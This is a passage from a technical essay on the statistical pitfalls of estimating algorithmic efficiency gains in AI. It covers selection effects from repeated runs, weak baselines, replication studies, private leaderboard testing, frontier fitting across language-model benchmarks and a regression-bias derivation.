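| Tries per paper, first year to last | Standard deviation between tries | Effect over ten years | Doubling time after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 5% of loss | adds a 2.6-fold false gain | 9.3 months |
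| 10 to 100 | 1% | adds a 1.2-fold false gain | 8.6 months |
| 10 to 100 | 0.2% | adds a 1.04-fold false gain | 8.4 months |
| 100 to 10 | 5% | hides a 2.6-fold real gain | 7.7 months |
| 50 throughout | any | none | 8.4 months |

A larger scaling exponent would shrink the false gain and the whole measured gain in the same proportion, so about a tenth of the trend in the first row is false whatever the exponent. The length of the window matters more. If tries rose from 10 to 100 in only two years, a measured doubling time of 8.4 months would correspond to a true one of about 16 months.

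Published experiments suggest that pure luck contributes very little. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran the first part of a standard transformer's training five times. The average loss was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005, or about 0.2%. Melis and colleagues found variation of about 0.4 perplexity points on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2, which is also about 0.2% of the loss. When they retrained their best models from new random starting points, the versions they had selected were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 1/20, that much luck has the same effect as only 3 or 4% more compute.

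Hyperparameters make a larger difference. Most combinations near the best settings that Melis and colleagues found came within 3 perplexity points of the best, or roughly 1% of loss. The difference is larger when the starting settings are poorer. A small LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 83.2 on WikiText-2, and tuning on WikiText-2 itself reduced this to 69.1, which lowered the loss by about 4%. A standard deviation of 1% therefore seems reasonable for groups that begin with good settings, and 5% is closer to an upper limit.

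The normal distribution probably exaggerates the benefit of a long search, because far more changes make a model worse than better. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one transformer variant, and only two beat the first. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, or about 6%, partly by using a slightly larger model. Its loss was still higher than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

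Good settings still help when somebody retrains the model, whereas luck does not carry over. Others can copy the settings and save compute without repeating the search. That saving is real for a regulator who wants to know how little compute followers need to match a capability, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether model designs have improved, because it reflects how much effort researchers put into searching.

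The number of tries may not have grown. Cheaper computing allows more of them, but models have also become larger, which makes each try more expensive. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a study of an extra training phase before ordinary pre-training, the researchers could not afford a full hyperparameter search above 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Developers can partly avoid this cost by tuning small models and extrapolating. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) predicted settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters this way, and the resulting loss was within 0.003 of the loss from a full search. Counting only the runs at full size would therefore understate how much tuning a large model has had.

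### Older models with poor tuning

If early researchers tuned their models badly, the dataset makes early methods look less efficient than they were. Later models then seem to have improved more than they did, and the fitted doubling time is too short.

Melis and colleagues documented this problem on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, two of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' dataset. They compared the LSTM (1997) with two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and a network found by automated search. They gave all three the same parameter budgets and tuned each automatically. On the Penn Treebank, the best published perplexities had been 65.4 for the highway network, with 24 million parameters, and 62.4 for the automated design, with 54 million. The retuned LSTM reached 59.6 with 10 million parameters and 58.3 with 24 million. Independently, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language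 Models* (2017) reported that a plain LSTM with good regularisation beat the previous best results on both benchmarks.

Retuning helped the older design most. A similar LSTM from 2016, with 28 million parameters, had a published perplexity of 69.0. Going from 69.0 to 58.3 lowers the loss by 4%, which is equivalent to using about 2.3 times as much compute if the exponent is 1/20. The highway network improved only from 65.4 to 62.2, equivalent to about 1.3 times as much compute. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, and they call such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a new model.

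If poor tuning held back the earliest models in a ten-year dataset by a factor of 2.3 and did not affect the latest ones, a measured doubling time of 8.4 months should be corrected to about 9.2 months. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations, which ruled out one way of correcting for such a difference in tuning.

As with any selection effect that stays constant over time, the trend is still right if models from every year fall equally short of their potential, or if every paper overstates its model's performance by the same percentage.

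### Weak baselines in new papers

A paper on a new method usually compares it with one or more older methods, called baselines. If researchers put less effort into tuning the baselines, the new method's advantage looks larger than it is, but its own score doesn't change. A trend fitted to scores is therefore affected only if the curator also records the baseline. This could happen under a rule like that of Ho and colleagues, which allows several models from one paper if their algorithms differ significantly. A badly tuned old design would then enter the sample with a recent date and make progress look too slow. A curator can prevent this by marking baselines and checking each against the best score previously published for the same method.

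Such a check would catch many errors in some fields. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared baseline results in papers on graph-structured data, such as molecules, with earlier results for the same methods. In 67.1% of papers, at least one baseline was significantly worse than an earlier result. The problem was less common on a group of benchmarks with a maintained leaderboard, where authors could easily look up the best earlier score.

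*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two similar findings. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with improving language models' reasoning, and found that the papers reported significantly lower scores for the original models than earlier sources had. McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than conventional numerical methods, and found that 60 understated the conventional methods' performance.

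Papers sometimes disclose that a comparison may be biased. *FON* (2026) introduces a new language-model design and tests it on WikiText-103. Every model in the comparison used the hyperparameters chosen while developing that design. The paper says that any resulting bias remains, but that the baselines performed about as well as published models of the same class. A curator could reasonably keep the new design's score and leave out the baselines.

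### Replications of published gains

Several groups have tested published improvements under common conditions. Narang and colleagues rebuilt many modifications of the transformer in one codebase, with fixed hyperparameters and roughly equal compute or parameter counts in most cases. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from researchers who had used the same codebase. To check for mistakes, the team contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new implementation was correct.

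Fixed hyperparameters may have favoured the standard transformer, because a new design can need different settings. Narang and colleagues respond that a useful improvement should not depend heavily on tuning, and that the chosen settings should, by luck, have suited a few more of the methods. These are fair points, but the result is better evidence of how easily published gains carry over than of how well each method can perform when tuned.

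Comparisons can also go wrong because of timing. Researchers normally lower the learning rate during training, and a model reaches its best loss only near the end of that schedule. Suppose a new method finishes before the baseline because its steps take less compute. If the two are compared at that moment, the baseline is partway through its schedule and looks worse than it would have if its schedule had been set to end then. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found this mistake in several papers on efficient training.

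They then tested six methods on two older language models, giving every run a fixed time budget and a complete schedule. With 24 hours of training, none of the methods improved performance on downstream tasks. One method, which starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make it deeper, reached a lower training loss, but this advantage shrank as the budget grew. By the same reasoning, dataset builders risk an error if they record unfinished checkpoints as final models.

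Optimizers are the procedures that update a model's parameters during training. Researchers commonly claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, then calculated how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative. It would need at most 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives, and about 1.1 times as much for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

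Much of the discrepancy came from the baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe from 2020 made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as efficient. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a twofold gain takes about eight months. Tuning each optimizer separately makes this comparison stronger evidence than a test with shared settings, but the exact ranking remains uncertain. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked some of the optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to its smaller batches of training data.

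A replication by Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, reached conclusions similar to those of Narang and colleagues. They tested 19 newer modifications or combinations on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. (They give the number as 20, but their results table includes the unmodified baseline in that count.) After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two were significantly better than the baseline and five were significantly worse. One of the two successful modifications then failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

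Repeated baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy. By the best-of-n calculation, if none of the 19 modifications had any effect, the best would still beat the baseline by about 0.4 points on average. The actual best, a change to how the model distributes its attention over earlier text, gained 0.9 points, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they chose the modifications to cover several categories rather than drawing them at random, so the success rate in this sample does not apply to all published ideas.

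A replication can find a smaller effect for reasons other than a weak baseline in the original paper. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* tuned both methods equally and found small differences, in some settings smaller than earlier papers had reported. Its explanations include differences in model design, training text and how performance was measured.

These replications matter most for estimates that multiply published gains together. If ten successive methods each have a published gain of twofold but a real gain of 1.4-fold, the published gains multiply to about 1,000-fold and the real gains to about 29-fold. A trend fitted to scores avoids this compounding because each score measures the methods' combined effect in an actual model.

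### Private tests behind public leaderboards

A company can make a similar selection on a leaderboard by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, ahead of its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

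They also submitted models themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies could be voting noise. But a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Real versions differ in quality, so the selected score would usually be higher still.

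The paper's own simulation is less helpful for judging the size of the effect, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Private testing can affect efficiency estimates that measure capability with Arena scores, but not datasets based on perplexity. Chatbot Arena began in 2023, so these estimates cover short periods, and a rapid increase in private testing during such a period could noticeably steepen the trend. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the company releases. An analyst could then match one model's score with another model's training compute. Scores from independent tests of the released version avoid both problems.

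## Fitting a line through the most compute-efficient models

Developers and dataset builders have usually favoured good results before an analyst sees the data. An analyst who fits an efficiency frontier then deliberately selects again by discarding every model that needed at least as much compute as an earlier one. A wrong compute estimate can put a model on the frontier as easily as better methods can.

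### The procedure

For each capability level, the analyst keeps the models that set a new record for low compute and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The analyst then combines the slopes from different levels.

Suppose five models reach the same performance level at half-year intervals, using 10, 20, 4, 6 and 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first, third and fifth are on the frontier. Their compute falls tenfold in two years, or by half an order of magnitude a year. Efficiency therefore grows 3.2-fold a year and doubles every 7.2 months.

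When combining levels, averaging the logarithms of the annual factors is safer than averaging the factors themselves, because large factors dominate an ordinary average. For example, gains of 10-fold and 1,000-fold average to 100-fold on a logarithmic scale but to 505-fold on a linear one.

### Retrained image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, got their 16-month doubling time by tracking the least compute needed to match AlexNet, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of photographs in the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown retrained the models, mostly with the suggested settings, and stopped counting compute once a model reached that accuracy. Counting the compute used after that point would make a model that went on to do much better look less efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy than it was.

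GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. Four later models set records of 11, 21, 25 and 44 times AlexNet's efficiency, the last of them EfficientNet in 2019.

Even with retraining, the result depends on how long the first model was trained. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, the efficiency gain would have been 30-fold, which implies a doubling time of about 18 months.

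The learning-rate schedule mattered more. Many of the newer models first matched AlexNet at exactly the 31st pass, when their learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often made measured efficiency two to four times as high. If EfficientNet benefited by that much, the gain under the old schedule would have been 11-fold to 22-fold, with a doubling time of roughly 20 to 25 months.

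Hernandez and Brown also compared pairs of models on other tasks. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier, fell tenfold in four years, so efficiency doubled every 17 months. In machine translation, it doubled every six months over three years. OpenAI repeated its project on the video game Dota 2 two months later with a fifth of the compute, a doubling time of 25 days. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Dota figure and a similar one for the game of Go cover short periods and mostly reflect one research group's work, so they aren't comparable with the rates for a whole field.

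### Language models from 2023 to 2025

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, December 2025) gives the most detailed frontier estimate for recent language models. Scher corrected some of Epoch AI's compute estimates, then combined the full set with scores from the ten-benchmark Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The main analysis uses only compute estimates that Epoch AI grades as confident or likely.

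The table gives the results for the nine levels that count towards the weighted mean. For the last column, Scher removed each frontier model in turn, recalculated the frontier and refitted the line.

| Score | Models at or above it | Models on the frontier | Period | Gain per year | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 9–22× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 1.2× – 10 million× |
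| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8–13× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× | 8–33× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 50–320× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 14–26× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 21–9,500× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 9–17,000× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 3,300–210,000× |

Three higher levels each had only two frontier models, released less than two months apart. Their gains were 2-fold, 11-fold and 6-fold a year. Scher included these gains in the median of 16-fold a year but gave them no weight in the weighted mean of 57-fold a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about two months.

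The weighted mean depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, and would be about 25-fold without it. Averaging the annual factors instead of their logarithms would have given about 3,600-fold, almost entirely because of that line.

The choice of compute estimates mattered less. The median was 13-fold and the weighted mean 47-fold with only the confident estimates, compared with 70-fold and 55-fold with all available estimates. Some older models' index scores were estimates rather than test results, so Scher also tried starting in July 2024, which gave a median of 17-fold and a weighted mean of 71-fold.

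Agreement among these versions is only partly reassuring, because they share most of their data. The levels also overlap, since a model that scores 40 counts as having reached 5, 10 and every other level below 40. One very efficient model can therefore steepen several lines at once, so nine levels provide much less evidence than nine separate datasets would.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, even though it used only about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older model. That is an 11-fold reduction, or about 47-fold a year. But Scher picked the pair partly because both models were near the frontier when they came out, so the comparison is more an illustration of the trend than a test of it.

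The newer model also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Scher estimates that running the full set of benchmarks cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Some of the saving in training compute therefore comes with a higher cost to run the model. Scher considers this a minor issue for catastrophic risk, because running a model for a dangerous task would usually cost little compared with a bad actor's budget.

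Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

### The dispute over inefficient first models

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for most of Scher's result. Shah described both as widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach a given level, almost any competently trained model that reaches it later will appear to show great progress. Shah expected that without these two models the method would give results similar to those of earlier work.

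Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. Llama 3.1-405B was on the frontier only at a score of 25, and was not the most influential model there. Removing Grok 3 from the line for a score of 45 still left a gain of more than 3,000-fold a year.

Shah conceded that the claim was wrong, but thought the weighted mean fell a lot for what was effectively the removal of one model, and preferred the median. More broadly, Shah objected that the estimates covered an implausibly wide range and changed with choices that should not matter. For example, when Scher included less reliable compute estimates, Grok 4 became the starting point at a score of 50, and the fitted gain was 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year.

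Scher replied that the exact number was uncertain, but that progress at most levels appeared to be well above the threefold a year Scher had previously believed. Shah accepted that threefold was too low for followers, and the two made similar forecasts for September 2026. They still disagreed, mainly about how to interpret the lines. Shah proposed reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because an average describes neither case.

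The leave-one-out results support Scher's view that no single model drives the trend. At eight of the nine levels, removing any one model still leaves a gain of about eightfold a year or more. But this test can't detect an error that affects most of the frontier. If several models are on the frontier because their compute estimates are too low, removing one leaves the others in place.

They also disagreed about closed models, whose developers do not publish their training compute. Scher argued that leaving them out could make progress look too fast. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, in which case Grok 3 would not have been on the frontier. Shah would usually expect the omission to make progress look too slow.

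Missing models can make the estimated efficiency gain too high or too low, depending on when they appeared. Suppose the first recorded model to reach a given performance level used 10²⁶ FLOP and the most efficient one a year later used 10²⁴, a 100-fold gain. If a missing closed model had reached that level three months before the first recorded one, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true gain would be 30-fold over 15 months, or about 15-fold a year. If the missing model instead appeared at the end of the year and used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the true gain would be more than 300-fold. An analyst who knows of closed models at that level can at least list their release dates to see which end of the line they would change.

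### Frontier and other estimates from the same data

Differences between datasets make it hard to tell how much fitting a frontier changes an estimate. Two studies applied several methods to the same collection of models.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated doubling times of 5.9 to 14.9 months at three fixed levels of capability, a range that includes the 8.4 months from their regression. They fitted each line to models within a range of losses and don't report keeping only the record-setting models, so these are fixed-capability estimates rather than strict frontiers.

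The loss ranges help explain the disagreement. Megatron-LM's ran from 2.87 to 3.06 and GPT-2's from 2.79 to 2.93, so the slowest and fastest estimates come from overlapping ranges. Gopher's range was much wider, from 1.87 to 2.32. If loss falls with compute to the power 1/20, as the regression implies, reaching a loss of 1.87 takes about 75 times as much compute as reaching 2.32 with the same methods. If later models in the range tended to have higher losses, the compute required would seem to fall even without better methods.

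*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a fuller comparison. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Their main method uses the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families, then used it to calculate b for every other model. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this is about sixfold.

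| Method | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from Llama families | 6× (1–50×) | 4.6 months |
| Models with the highest b, k from Llama families | 9× (3–40×) | 3.8 months |
| Most capable models, k from all models | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) | 8.4 months |
| Models with the highest b, k from all models | 3.5× (2.6–4.8×) | 6.6 months |
| Regression on compute and date | 20× (7–40×) | 2.8 months |
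| Least compute at a fixed capability, median | 10× (2–400×) | 3.6 months |

The last row comes closest to the procedure described above and covers ten overlapping ranges of capability, each 0.3 units wide. Compute fell 300-fold a year for capabilities between 1.3 and 1.6, but only tenfold a year for those between 1.4 and 1.7. Such a large change from a small shift in the range suggests that a few models determine each result.

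The width of the ranges also adds error, which can create or hide a year of progress. With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about six times as much compute, or a year of progress at the main estimate.

Ho and colleagues considered the fixed-capability results less reliable than their main estimate and put them in an appendix. Scher disagreed, pointing out that the main estimate takes k from only 12 models. The result does depend heavily on which of the three Llama families k comes from. Among the most capable models, the gain is fourfold a year with k from Llama 2 and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1.

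In the table, frontier estimates are not consistently faster than other estimates. The regression gives 20-fold, twice the fixed-capability median. Changing only how k is estimated reduces the main estimate from 6-fold to 2.7-fold. On these data, the assumed effect of compute matters at least as much as the choice to follow record-setters.

The same paper reversed the procedure by holding compute roughly fixed and tracking the rise in the best capability. Across 19 compute levels, the median gain was about 0.4 capability units a year. With k at 0.168, this is equivalent to an 11-fold gain in efficiency a year, close to the fixed-capability median. But individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, so the reversed method is just as unstable.

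### Efficiency per parameter and per dollar

Other studies apply the same idea to different quantities, and people sometimes quote their results as though they measured training compute. The best known is *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with two billion parameters that performs like a reference model with six billion has a density of 3.

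They calculated densities for 29 open models that had only been pre-trained, and fitted a line through the highest densities over time. The maximum density doubled about every 95 days. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a later version that extended the sample to 51 models and gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025.

These doubling times describe capability per parameter, not training efficiency. A developer can halve a model's parameters and double its training tokens without changing the training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to larger and better training datasets. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which takes almost 11 times as much compute for a model of the same size. The densing law is therefore more useful for predicting the capability of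 models that fit on a phone than for setting a threshold on training compute.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the maximum density on one benchmark grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT. They say one likely reason is an increase in good open models with only a few billion parameters. These models may well have used better methods, but having more of them would raise the expected maximum even if methods had stayed the same.

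The trend also depends on which ability is tested. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on factual knowledge. At a given number of parameters, scores rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, they would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The paper says this falsifies the densing law, but it also accepts that density has increased on reasoning benchmarks, and its trend covers all the models rather than only the best. A fairer conclusion is that the law does not apply to the storage of facts.

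Prices track training compute even less directly. Tadepalli cites a study by Cottier and colleagues that found the price of using a model with a fixed capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and capability level. These declines partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins, and the practice of training small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of hardware and estimated that prices for open-weight models on one set of difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. This adjusted figure is a better starting point for using price trends as evidence that training efficiency is improving quickly.

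### How the least compute can fall without better methods

Errors in compute estimates do not cancel out on a frontier as they can in an average. If the estimate for one model is ten times too high and the estimate for another is ten times too low, the first model usually drops off the frontier and the second sets a record. If efficiency truly grows threefold a year, other developers would need about two years to match that record.

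This happened in an early version of Scher's analysis, which used Epoch AI's figures without corrections and found rates as high as 200-fold a year. Scher traced these rates to a few models with mistaken compute estimates, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. It is therefore worth checking the models on the frontier, but an analyst should also check those just above it. Checking only the frontier would remove false records without restoring real ones hidden by overestimates of compute.

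Underestimating a model's compute near the end of the period makes the line too steep. An underestimate near the beginning makes progress look too slow, because it lowers the starting point and can keep real later improvements off the frontier.

More models also mean more chances for a record. Suppose that developers' methods do not improve at all, but that the compute used to reach a certain level varies between models with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. In the first year, five models have reached the level. Two years later, 50 have. If the logarithm of compute is normally distributed, the best-of-n calculation puts the expected minimum 1.16 standard deviations below the mean for five models and 2.25 below it for 50. The least compute on record therefore falls by

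10^(0.5 × (2.25 − 1.16)) ≈ 3.5

This looks like a doubling time of about 13 months, though nothing has improved except the number of attempts.

A spread of half an order of magnitude is not extreme. The 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 orders of magnitude. On mathematics questions, the gap was 186-fold, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.89 orders of magnitude.

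| Standard deviation between models, in orders of magnitude | Fall in least compute as models rise from 5 to 50 | Apparent doubling time over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9× | 27 months |
| 0.5 | 3.5× | 13 months |
| 0.63 | 4.8× | 11 months |
| 0.89 | 9.2× | 7.5 months |

Real progress makes this effect smaller, because older models become less likely to hold the record. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.5, suppose that methods also improve threefold a year and that the 45 additional models arrive at an even pace. The growing number of models then multiplies the real ninefold gain over two years by only about 1.6, so the apparent doubling time is about 6.3 months instead of the true 7.6. The bias is therefore most serious when progress is slow or the period is too short for real improvements to accumulate much.

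Scher's line for a score of 30 covers less than nine months, during which the lowest compute used to reach that score fell about sevenfold. One model had reached the score at the start of the line, and 31 had by the end of the data. If methods had not improved and compute varied randomly between models with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the increase from 1 to 31 models would be expected to lower the minimum about 11-fold. This calculation exaggerates the role of chance, because many of the 31 models were far more capable than a score of 30 required and had little chance of setting a record for low compute. Still, the slope of such a short line is weak evidence on its own that methods improved.

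A wasteful first model adds a third kind of error. If it used w times as much compute as the best methods of its time required, a line from the first model to the last gives an annual gain of

r × w^(1/T)

where r is the true annual gain and T is the length of the period in years. Suppose that the true gain is tenfold a year and the first model used five times as much compute as necessary. The line shows a gain of 50-fold a year over one year, 22-fold over two years and 14-fold over five.

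Scher gives an example from the line for a score of 45, where Grok 3 is the first model. About a week after its release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to the estimates. Developers did not make a tenfold improvement in that week. Ho and colleagues describe a similar case in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Treating this as a monthly trend would imply that compute efficiency improves more than 200 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

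The first model to score above a level can also be much more capable than that level requires. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in Scher's main dataset above 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier, weaker models lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate. The lines for all four levels therefore start from GPT-4's compute, although a developer could surely have reached a score of 5 with much less. Scher partly allowed for this by giving the lowest levels less weight.

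For each level, an analyst should report how many models are on the frontier, which dates they cover and how many models reached the level in each year. Readers could then see that a line through two points that are five weeks apart is less trustworthy than a line through eight points over two years. Other methods rely less on individual records. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), for example, fits a high percentile of performance at each amount of compute instead of the single best result.

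### When a frontier is the right measure

A regulator who wants to know how little compute a dangerous capability requires needs a minimum rather than an average over all models. If the scores and compute estimates are correct, each model on the frontier reached the capability with the compute listed for it. The frontier is then an upper limit on the compute required, because a secret or future model may need less.

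For this purpose, a record that results from many attempts can still be real, because others may be able to copy the methods, but one that results from a wrong compute estimate gives them nothing to copy. Scher also included distilled models, because followers can make them. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run.

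Extrapolating the line is riskier than reading its current level. The next record is likely to be a smaller improvement if the early slope was steep because the first model wasted compute, or because the number of developers was growing unusually fast. A line fitted to followers' models may also mislead forecasts of what a leading developer could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because those models may depend on copying another developer's model that took more compute to train.

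A frontier can also understate progress. Developers seldom try to reach an old performance level with as little compute as possible, because they want their models to do better. Hernandez and Brown point out that only AlexNet's developers had optimised for AlexNet's level, so tuning the later models for that level could only have increased the measured gain. The problem is worse in datasets that record only each model's final compute. A recent model may far exceed the old level after using several times the compute needed to reach it, but the dataset contains no smaller version of the model.

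More importantly, a frontier begins only when somebody reaches the capability, so it leaves out the earlier improvements that made this possible. AlexNet was a major advance over previous image classifiers, but as the starting point of the line it counts as zero progress. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They argue that new capabilities may represent efficiency gains of 100-fold or more that their measurements leave out, and that the 44-fold figure may therefore greatly understate progress in image classification. No frontier can measure these gains directly, because nobody trained the enormous older models the comparison would require.

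## Fitting all models when compute depends on algorithm quality

A regression on all models does not depend on a few record-setters, but it has to estimate both the effect of compute and algorithmic efficiency from the same models. This causes error if developers with better methods tend to use more or less compute than others. Whitfill worked out this error, using Ho and colleagues' language-model estimate as an example.

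In their equation, efficiency depends only on a model's publication date, which implies that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good methods in 2025. Differences between developers' methods would just add noise if they were unrelated to compute. But Whitfill expects them to be related, because developers choose how much compute to use, often after testing their methods in small experiments.

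### The error in a model with data only

Whitfill simplifies the scaling law by assuming unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss, so that only training data matters:

ln L = ln B − β(ln D + gt + ε)

As before, L is loss, D is training tokens, β is the data exponent and t is years since the reference year. g is now the true yearly rate at which methods make better use of data. The last term, ε, is latent algorithm quality. A developer with ε = 0.69 gets as much from its data as the average developer that year would get from twice the data. ε has no trend over time because g already captures any trend in quality.

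The analyst cannot observe ε and has to regress loss on data and date alone. Suppose two developers publish in the same year. One has average methods and trains on 10 billion tokens. The other trains on 100 billion with methods that are twice as efficient, so its model performs as if it were trained on 200 billion with average methods. The analyst attributes the improvement from a 20-fold difference in effective data to a tenfold difference in actual data, and overestimates the exponent by 30% (ln 20 / ln 10 = 1.30). If the second developer's methods were half as efficient as average, the estimated exponent would be 30% too low.

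To get the general formula, split log data into a trend and a remainder: ln D = constant + ht + u. Here h is the yearly growth of datasets in log units, and u is how far a model's dataset lies above or below the trend. Then define

r = Cov(ln D, ε) / Var(u)

If a dataset is one log unit above the trend, r is how much better its developer's methods are on average. The best linear prediction of ε is therefore r(ln D − ht), plus a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives

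ln L = constant − β[(1 + r) ln D + (g − hr)t] + noise

The fitted exponent is β(1 + r) and the fitted date coefficient is β(g − hr). Estimated progress is the second divided by the first:

fitted rate = (g − hr)/(1 + r) = g − (g + h)r/(1 + r)

When r is positive, the regression overestimates the exponent on data. Because datasets have grown, it then attributes to data some improvements that came from better methods, and so underestimates the rate of progress. When r is negative, both errors reverse.

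Whitfill's theorem is the same result in terms of covariances. The error in the rate has the opposite sign to the covariance between log data and quality. The theorem assumes that datasets grow, that more data helps, that methods improve, and that r is above −1. If r were below −1, the fitted exponent would be negative, implying that more data makes models worse, and an analyst would surely notice.

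For example, let g = 0.45 and h = 0.9, which means that datasets grow about 2.5-fold a year.

| r | Fitted exponent, relative to the true one | Fitted rate per year | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.225 | 37 months |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 18.5 months |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 months |

The errors are lopsided, because a negative r shrinks the number the analyst divides by. With these values, an r above 0.5 would even make methods appear to get worse. The error would remain even in an infinitely large sample, so collecting more models of the same kind does not help, and ordinary confidence intervals do not include it.

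### Whitfill's simulation

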